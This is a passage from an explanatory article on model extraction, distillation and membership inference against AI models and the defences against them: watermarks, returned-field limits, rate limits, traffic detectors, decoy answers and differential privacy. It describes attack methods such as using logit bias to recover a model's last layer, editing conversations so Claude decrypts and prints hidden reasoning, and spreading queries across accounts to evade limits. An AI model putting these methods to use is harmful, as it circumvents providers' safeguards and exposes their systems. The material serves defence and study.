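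The researchers wrote that their work "cannot causally establish distillation". They face the same problem as the novelist with a suspicious membership score, because nobody has a version of Kimi K3 that is identical except that it never trained on Claude's or GPT's reasoning. The other two models show that such resemblance isn't universal, but they also differ from Kimi in their data and training methods. The negative result doesn't rule out distillation by DeepSeek either. Anthropic's largest count for the company comes from July, possibly after DeepSeek had finished training the model in the study, and further training can also remove habits a model learned from its teacher.

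If researchers had tested Kimi K3 only through Moonshot's service, its resemblance to Claude might have come from the service forwarding requests to Claude. Because the model's weights are public, researchers can rule this out by running it on their own computers.

A provider could obtain much stronger evidence by planting a random signal in its model's replies. Suppose it picks 40 pairs of interchangeable words, such as "begin" and "start", and flips a coin for each pair to decide which word its model should use more often. It then checks which word of each pair a suspected student uses more often. A student that had never learned from those replies would have a 1/2 chance of matching each coin flip, whatever its own preferences, so it would match about 20. The chance of it matching at least 32 is less than 1 in 10,000. The provider can calculate this false positive rate because it made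 the random choices itself, as with a planted canary.

Sun and colleagues describe an existing system, ModelShield, in which the provider instructs its model to insert watermark words and later looks for them in the suspect model's output. They also mention an imitation method that is more resistant to watermarks because it doesn't train the student to repeat the target's exact replies. A missing watermark therefore wouldn't prove that the suspect model wasn't trained to imitate the target. Finding the watermark would show that the student learned from the marked replies, but not who collected them.

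### Why agreement proves neither shared weights nor shared data

Two good models agree often simply because both are usually right. If one has an accuracy of a and the other b, the share of inputs on which both are right is at least

a + b − 1

Two classifiers that are each 95% accurate must agree on at least 90% of inputs, even if they were developed independently. In the ImageNet experiment, the student that never queried the target reached a fidelity of 95.1%, about one percentage point below the student that used 1.3 million queries. Shared mistakes are more informative than shared correct answers, so an investigator should look at the inputs where the suspected teacher is wrong. However, two models may also make the same mistake because a photograph is blurred or a source they both learned from is wrong.

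Agreement on ordinary inputs also says little about the weights. Jagielski and colleagues trained students on a target's replies about small pictures of clothing, using the target's own training pictures but different random settings. They then compared the models on three kinds of input:

| Input | Students' agreement with the target |
|---|---|
| Unseen pictures of clothing | 93.4% |
| Pictures altered to mislead the target | 67.1% |
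| Random pixels | 60.2% |

Even with the same random settings, agreement on unseen clothing images rose only to 93.7%, because graphics processors introduce small variations. These can push training towards different weights, and the resulting models differ most on inputs unlike the training data. A student trained only to imitate its target therefore can't be expected to match it as closely as the recovered digit classifier described earlier matched its own.

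The same experiment shows that sharing training data doesn't guarantee agreement. These students had the target's exact training pictures and still disagreed with it on more than 6% of unseen ones. The ImageNet students agreed with their target on most photographs without access to the billion photographs it had trained on. An investigator therefore can't conclude from high fidelity that the student's developer ever had the target's training data.

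### Training records that leak through a student

A student model can still reveal something about its teacher's training data. Developers have sometimes proposed distillation as a privacy measure because the student is trained only on the teacher's replies, never on the private records. Jagielski, Nasr and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Students Parrot Their Teachers* and found that distillation alone gives only limited protection.

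One attack adapts LiRA for when the attacker can query only the student. The attacker trains many teachers, half of them on data that includes the record, and then trains a student on each teacher's replies to a separate set of inputs. These students serve as LiRA's reference models.

The attack can work even if nobody queried the teacher on the record itself, because a training record also changes the teacher's outputs for related inputs. Suppose the hospital's drug failed for one patient with very unusual measurements. A flexible model trained on his case might predict a 30% chance of success for similar patients, rather than the 60% it would have predicted without it. A student trained on its predictions for those patients would learn the lower figure and would probably apply it to him too.

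Some of the membership signal is lost between teacher and student. As an invented example, suppose the scores of teachers trained with and without the record differ on average by two standard deviations, and the scores of their students by one. If the scores are normally distributed, the AUC falls from 0.92 to 0.76, and the TPR at an FPR of 0.1% falls from 14% to 2%. Jagielski, Nasr and colleagues found their attacks strongest when the teacher's and student's data were similar, or when the attacker could insert records into the teacher's training set.

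With language models, private text can also reach a student directly. Anthropic says that the conversations Xiaomi, Moonshot and DeepSeek fed to Claude contained names, email addresses and company data from hundreds of users. If a developer trains a student on those conversations, the users' records become part of the student's training data, whether or not the teacher trained on them. A passage from a novel that the teacher reproduces in a reply can enter the training data the same way. A correct positive result from a membership test would then show that the student had trained on the passage, but not that its developer had ever possessed the book.

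## What do restrictions on returned fields and query volume stop?

Hiding a model's scores makes membership tests harder but doesn't prevent them. Removing the logit bias setting blocks the most efficient way to recover a language model's last layer. Limits on query volume mostly hinder imitation. Of these measures, only differential privacy limits what any number of queries can reveal about a training record, but it doesn't prevent people from recovering the model's weights or imitating its behaviour.

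### What the main interfaces return in late 2026

The papers cited earlier differ on what commercial APIs return, from text alone to log-probabilities for the 20 most likely tokens. The providers' documentation shows that either can be right, depending on the model.

According to OpenAI's *Create chat completion*, a request can return the log-probability of each token the model writes, along with up to 20 likely tokens at each position. The caller can also add a bias between −100 and 100 to any token's logit. Support for these options varies by model. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* says a request can ask for log-probabilities only with reasoning switched off, which is possible on GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna but not on GPT-6 Astra or GPT-6.1 Sol. The guide doesn't list logit bias among the settings to remove, but in August 2025 Microsoft listed it as unsupported on its Azure reasoning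 models.

Google introduced log-probabilities for Gemini on its Vertex AI cloud service in July 2025 (*Unlock Gemini’s reasoning*). LangChain, which makes software for calling many companies' models, gives the permitted number of candidates as 1 to 20. Google Cloud's published list of settings does not include logit bias. Access to log-probabilities has also been unreliable. One developer wrote in *Logprobs is not enabled for Gemini models* that access had come and gone for almost a year, and another reported in *Missing logprobs support in Next Gen "Interactions" API (GenerationConfig_2)* that Google's newer interface lacked the log-probability fields.

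The sample replies in Anthropic's *Thinking* contain text and an encrypted copy of the model's reasoning, but no probabilities. The caller can request a summary of the reasoning, written by a different model, but no setting returns the original. OpenAI's newer interface also offers encrypted reasoning tokens (*Create a model response*).

Hidden reasoning also interferes with membership tests that use only text. If the model reasons before each of the next-word answers that WPMIA collects, its answer depends on that reasoning as well as on the passage, and the tester pays for the extra tokens. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* lists prices of $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens. At those prices, a request with 500 input tokens and 200 output tokens would cost 1.5 cents, so the 960 requests for a 32-word passage would cost about $14. The same test cost about $1.20 per passage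 on GPT-5-Chat.

Some models no longer let the caller write the start of the model's reply, which would be a convenient way to make it continue a passage. Anthropic's *Migration guide* says that Claude Fable 5.1 rejects requests that do this. A tester can still put the passage in the prompt and ask for the next word, but the result then depends more on how the model follows instructions.

### Rounding, hiding and disguising scores

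*Confidence masking* defences return less accurate information about a model's confidence without changing its predicted labels. The simplest is rounding. Suppose a classifier gives the correct label a probability of 0.9999 if it trained on a photograph and 0.998 if it didn't. LiRA's rescaled score, log(p / (1 − p)), is 9.2 in the first case and 6.2 in the second. Rounding to two decimals removes this difference because both probabilities become 1.00.

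An attacker can often recover the difference that rounding hides by making the input harder to classify. For example, they might blur a photograph so that the model's confidence is 0.74 if the photograph was in the training data and 0.61 if it wasn't, a difference that is visible even with two decimals. Shokri and colleagues tried returning fewer classes and fewer decimals when they first proposed membership inference, and found that their attack still worked.

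MemGuard, which Jia, Salem and colleagues introduced in 2019, disguises the scores instead. It works as follows:

1. The provider trains its own attack classifier to tell members from non-members using the target's list of probabilities.
2. For each query, it searches for a small change to the list that would leave this classifier undecided, with a membership probability near 50%.
3. It accepts only changes that keep the same class on top, and limits how far the probabilities may move on average.
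4. It returns the altered list.

For example, the customer might receive 0.70, 0.20 and 0.10 instead of 0.97, 0.02 and 0.01. The attacker can't average out the change by repeating the query, because the provider returns the same altered list every time.

The third step is the weakness. Since the top class never changes, the decision boundary stays where it was, and an attacker can ignore the probabilities and measure the record's distance from that boundary. Choquette-Choo and colleagues found that their label-only attacks worked as well with MemGuard in place as without it. Confidence masking raises the number of queries an attacker needs per record from one to somewhere between a few and a few thousand. It also harms honest customers who need the probabilities. For example, a doctor deciding whether to prescribe the hospital's drug might act differently on a probability of 0.70 than on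 one of 0.97.

If a language model's API returns only the top 20 tokens, a tester can still put an upper limit on the probability of any token left out. When the true next token isn't on the list, at least 20 others are at least as likely, so its probability can't be above 1/21, or 4.8%. In the Min-K% example, training raised the probability of two surprising words from 0.01 to 0.05. At 0.05 they would have to be on the list, but at 0.01 they might not be, so a missing word is some evidence that the text wasn't in the training data. Removing all log-probabilities hides more, because the tester then has to estimate each one from repeated samples.

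These restrictions do little to hinder extraction, since the attacker wants the text itself. They also do little to prevent imitation. In the ImageNet experiment described earlier, a student that never queried the target came within one or two percentage points of students trained on the target's probabilities.

### Removing logit bias and adding noise

The cheap attack on a language model's last layer fails without a logit bias, because repeating a prompt returns the same 20 tokens. NightVision works without one, but it costs far more and only roughly estimates the model's width. It wouldn't work on GPT-6 Astra, which returns no log-probabilities and doesn't let the caller set the temperature.

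A provider that wants to keep both logit bias and log probabilities can refuse to combine them in one request, as Carlini, Paleka and colleagues suggested. An attacker who can set a logit bias but receives only text could still carry out the attack, with about fifteen times as many queries. Removing logit bias altogether inconveniences customers who use it to ban words or restrict the model to a fixed set of answers.

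Removing the logit bias also makes membership tests harder on models that return log-probabilities, because the tester can then get exact values only for words in the returned list.

Adding random noise to the logits would also protect the last layer. Noise makes the replies vary in every direction, so with enough noise, the attacker can't count the directions that reveal the model's width. If the noise is fresh each time, the attacker can send each prompt repeatedly and average the replies, but 100 repetitions reduce the noise only tenfold. The provider could prevent even that reduction by always using the same noise for the same prompt.

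Choosing how much noise to add is difficult. Noise that moves a logit by 0.01 changes a token's probability by about 1% of its value, which few customers would notice, but an attacker can average it away or work around it. Noise of 1 would multiply or divide the odds between two tokens by 2.7, and customers who use those odds to rank search results or flag doubtful answers would do so much less accurately.

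### What do volume limits slow down?

OpenAI limits how many requests and tokens an account may use per minute. For GPT-6 Astra, the limits are 5,000 requests and 1 million tokens on the lowest tier, and 15,000 requests and 40 million tokens on the highest. The next table compares attacks described earlier with the lower request limit. It ignores the token limit and whether GPT-6 Astra returns the fields each attack needs.

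| Goal | Queries | Time at 5,000 per minute |
|---|---|---|
| Test one photograph with LiRA | 18 | less than a second |
| Test a 32-word passage with WPMIA, using 10 samples per word | 960 | 12 seconds |
| Imitate how a model grades answers | 2,000 | 24 seconds |
| Find a language model's width, using logit bias and five log-probabilities | 4.2 million | 14 hours |
| The exchanges that Anthropic attributed to MiniMax | 13 million | 43 hours |
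| The exchanges that Anthropic attributed to Alibaba | 151 million | 21 days |
| Recover a 14,000-parameter classifier from its labels | 5.3 billion | 2 years |

A query limit high enough not to affect ordinary customers would never interrupt a single membership test. The test may need even fewer requests than the table suggests. On models that support the option, OpenAI lets one request return up to 128 alternative replies, so a tester could collect 100 samples of the next word with one request.

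Imitation reaches the token limit sooner, because a useful training example may contain pages of code or reasoning. If each of the 151 million exchanges used 5,000 tokens, collecting them would take 1.4 years on the lowest tier and 13 days on the highest. Imitators can avoid this delay by spreading their queries across many accounts. Based on figures in Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese AI Firms Hit Claude with Distillation Attacks, Anthropic Warns*, the campaigns Anthropic reported in February averaged roughly 670 exchanges per account, fewer than the 960 needed to test one short passage. A cap low enough to stop such accounts would also stop many paying customers.

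Fortune also reports that one cluster of accounts spread its requests across different API keys and cloud providers, which makes it harder for any one company to count them all.

A provider can also limit only the requests that reveal the most. In *Get logprobs at output token level*, a developer using an older Gemini model reported reaching a daily limit on log-probability requests after three calls. A cap like that would make membership tests that rely on log-probabilities very slow without affecting anyone who needs only text, including imitators.

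### Looking for a campaign in the traffic

Since a well-run campaign may show nothing unusual in any one account, some researchers have looked for it in larger samples of traffic. Liu, Guo and Dong (2026), in *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks*, compare each batch of 1,500 incoming queries with past queries from ordinary users. A small language model first turns every query into an embedding. The detector then measures the difference between the batches with a statistic called *maximum mean discrepancy*:

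MMD² = average similarity within the new batch + average similarity within the old batch − 2 × average similarity between them

If both batches come from the same mix of users, the terms roughly cancel. If similarity is 0.36 within the new batch, 0.30 within the old one and 0.31 between them, the result is 0.36 + 0.30 − 2 × 0.31 = 0.04, which suggests that something has changed. The provider sets the alarm threshold by comparing ordinary batches with one another, so it needs no examples of attacks.

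Liu and colleagues tried this on fourteen pairings of attack queries with ordinary ones. The false positive rate was 0.3%, and detection depended on the attacker's share of the batch:

| Attacker's share of the 1,500 queries | Batches detected |
|---|---|
| 5% | 59.0% |
| 10% | 93.7% |
| 25% or more | 100% |

PRADA, an older detector, caught 77.8% of batches that contained only attack queries and wrongly flagged 7.3% of ordinary ones. The new detector is much better, but most of its alarms can still be false when attacks are rare, as with membership tests when members are rare. If one batch in 1,000 contains an attack campaign that makes up 10% of its queries, only about 24% of the alarms will be real. An alarm also doesn't identify which accounts were responsible.

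The test conditions probably favoured the detector. Many of the attack queries came from different sources than the ordinary ones. For example, encyclopedia text was sent to a model that normally received film reviews. Detection was harder when the attack queries were closer in meaning to the ordinary ones. In the campaigns that Anthropic described, the queries were largely for programming and tool use, which many of its customers also request. A sudden rise in ordinary users asking a new kind of homework question might also look like an attack.

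A single membership test would be very hard to find this way, because its eighteen queries are only 1.2% of a batch. The 960 queries for a language-model test repeat the same few sentences, so they would stand out if they arrived together in one account's traffic, but not if the provider mixed them with many other users' requests.

### Wasting an imitator's queries

Another approach makes the replies less useful for training instead of blocking the imitator. In *Let Them Steal*, Dai and Dong (2026) plant decoys in a model's answers, using true facts of almost no practical use, such as obsolete medical theories. For each subject, the system builds a network of 1,500 such topics, each linked to three others. When a user's behaviour looks suspicious, the system adds a sentence to its answers that mentions one of these topics. An automated imitator that chooses its next question from names in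 the last reply may follow the links from one topic to the next, using up its query budget on material that won't help its student model.

The decoys reduced the student's agreement with its target, GPT-4.1, by an average of 6.2% in tests on medicine, finance and law with budgets of 100 to 2,000 queries. Dai and Dong report no loss of accuracy for ordinary users. The reduction is small for a defence aimed at one kind of imitator, and the decoys would not affect someone working through a fixed list of programming problems, who would never follow the links.

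The defence is also slow to start. The suspicion score rises with long questions, words such as "define" and "explain", and continued use within a session. With the published settings, a long question full of such words scores 0.50, and the score doesn't pass the 0.60 threshold until the imitator has used about a seventh of its budget in the same session. An imitator can delay the defence further by splitting the work across sessions.

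*Lossless Anti-Distillation Sampling* (Diao, Gai and colleagues, 2026) addresses the use of many accounts. In its method, the random numbers that decide each token depend on the meaning of the question and on how many times the account has asked something similar. Someone with one account gets fresh random numbers each time and can't tell that the method is in use. But if 50 accounts each ask the same question for the first time, they all get the same reply.

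In the simplest version, K accounts that each send T queries collect only T different replies instead of K × T. The gap between a student's performance on its training data and on new data then shrinks in proportion to 1/√T instead of the usual 1/√(K × T), so with 50 accounts it could be about seven times as large. The full method does this only for questions with similar meanings, so the effect is weaker for an imitator who asks about many different things.

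Diao and colleagues tested the method on images, mathematics and programming, and found that student models did worse. The method doesn't flag anyone, so it has no false positives in the usual sense. It wouldn't hinder an imitator who sends every query through one large account, but that account would be easier to notice and would face the volume limits. It could also affect a membership tester who spreads the samples for one word across ten accounts, because the accounts would receive copies of each other's answers.

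### Anthropic's claim of a 90 to 99% cut

Anthropic's newest measures mainly protect Claude's hidden reasoning. Customers have to send this reasoning back in encrypted blocks with each new message so that the model can continue. Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* explains that imitators exploited this by editing the conversation before a block, which could get Claude to decrypt its reasoning and print it.

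The API now checks that the earlier messages, tools and instructions are unchanged. If they have changed, it returns an error or, if the developer has chosen this option, drops the block. The check applies to every account on Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, and to accounts created since 31 August 2026 on four slightly older models. On several models, only the account that created a block, or an account linked to that one, can use it. This makes it harder for an imitator to move collected conversations to a new account after a ban.

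On 12 October, Anthropic said that these and other measures had made the number of reasoning tokens extracted "10 to 100 times lower than it was before", a reduction of 90 to 99% (The Straits Times, *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks*). The measures include bans, usage caps, charges for blocked queries and a two-stage classifier that blocks extraction attempts (The Tribune, *Anthropic strengthens defences against distillation attacks against Claude*). The company banned tens of thousands of accounts, some less than two hours after a campaign began (Clubic, *Anthropic pense avoir trouvé comment protéger Claude de ses copieurs*).

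Clubic notes that the estimate comes from Anthropic's internal evaluations, and that the company doesn't know how long the defences will hold against new techniques. Any such count includes only extraction that Anthropic recognises, so a campaign it missed both before and after the change wouldn't affect the count.

The figure also measures tokens of reasoning, not how good the resulting students are. Final answers are still available, and OpenAI's experiment showed that a student can learn a good deal from them. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* calls quantity a crude measure of impact and notes that a teacher's outputs sometimes make a student worse. A 99% cut in harvested reasoning could therefore be a large or a small loss to the imitator, depending on what the remaining 1% contains.

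Anthropic puts the false positive rate below 0.1%. If that applies to individual requests, up to 1,000 in every million legitimate ones would be refused. Since 24 September, the company has charged for some blocked requests. Developers have also had to change software that shortens or rewrites old messages.

### Differential privacy

The measures so far limit what an attacker can see or how often they can query the model. Differential privacy works earlier, during training. At each step, the software works out how each record in the batch would change the weights, shrinks any change above a fixed size to that size, adds the changes together and adds random noise. The noise is large enough that nobody can reliably tell from the result whether a given record was in the batch.

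The guarantee compares two training sets that are identical except for one record. For any outcome,

P(outcome with the record) ≤ e^ε × P(outcome without it) + δ

As before, a smaller ε is stricter, and δ is a small allowance for exceptions. Now let the outcome be "the membership test says member". The probability on the left is then the true positive rate, and the one on the right is the false positive rate, so

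TPR ≤ e^ε × FPR + δ

With an FPR of 0.1%, a δ of 10⁻⁵ and an ε of 1, the TPR can be at most 2.718 × 0.001 + 0.00001, or about 0.27%. The table shows how quickly the cap rises:

| ε | Highest possible TPR at an FPR of 0.1% |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.17% |
| 1 | 0.27% |
| 2 | 0.74% |
| 4 | 5.5% |
| 8 | no useful cap |

For ε = 8, the formula gives 298%, which rules nothing out. If ε = 1 and one candidate in 100 is a member, at most 2.7% of the flagged records would be members, so the attacker would learn very little from a positive result.

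This guarantee holds for every possible test, including ones nobody has invented. It doesn't depend on the query budget or the returned fields, because everything the model returns is computed from weights that already satisfy the guarantee. Publishing the weights wouldn't weaken it.

A high ε doesn't mean that attacks will succeed, since the formula describes the worst case. *Evaluations of Machine Learning Privacy Defenses are Misleading* compared five defences that offer no formal guarantee with differentially private training, which was tuned for accuracy and used an ε too high to give a meaningful guarantee. None of the five combined privacy and accuracy as well as the differentially private training did.

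Differential privacy does not protect the model's weights or behaviour from being copied. If the hospital trained its drug model this way, the noise would change the eleven parameters, but eleven queries would still recover the changed ones. A student could imitate the model as easily as before. The guarantee limits how much one patient's record affects the model, while someone copying the model wants what it learned from all the patients together.

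The main drawback of differential privacy is that it lowers the model's quality. In September 2025 Google released VaultGemma, a language model with 1 billion parameters, trained from the start with differential privacy at an ε of at most 2 and a δ of about 10⁻¹⁰. When Google gave it 50 tokens from training documents, it showed no detectable tendency to reproduce the next 50. But Google judged its performance to be similar to that of ordinary models from about five years earlier, such as the 1.5-billion-parameter GPT-2.

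VaultGemma's guarantee covers one sequence of 1,024 tokens, with an ε of 2. If the same information appears in several sequences, their ε values add up. Five copies of a letter would have a combined ε of 10, which is too high to usefully limit what a test could reveal about the letter. A novel of 100,000 tokens fills about 98 sequences. The guarantee would limit what a test could reveal about any one of them, but the combined ε for the whole book would be 196.
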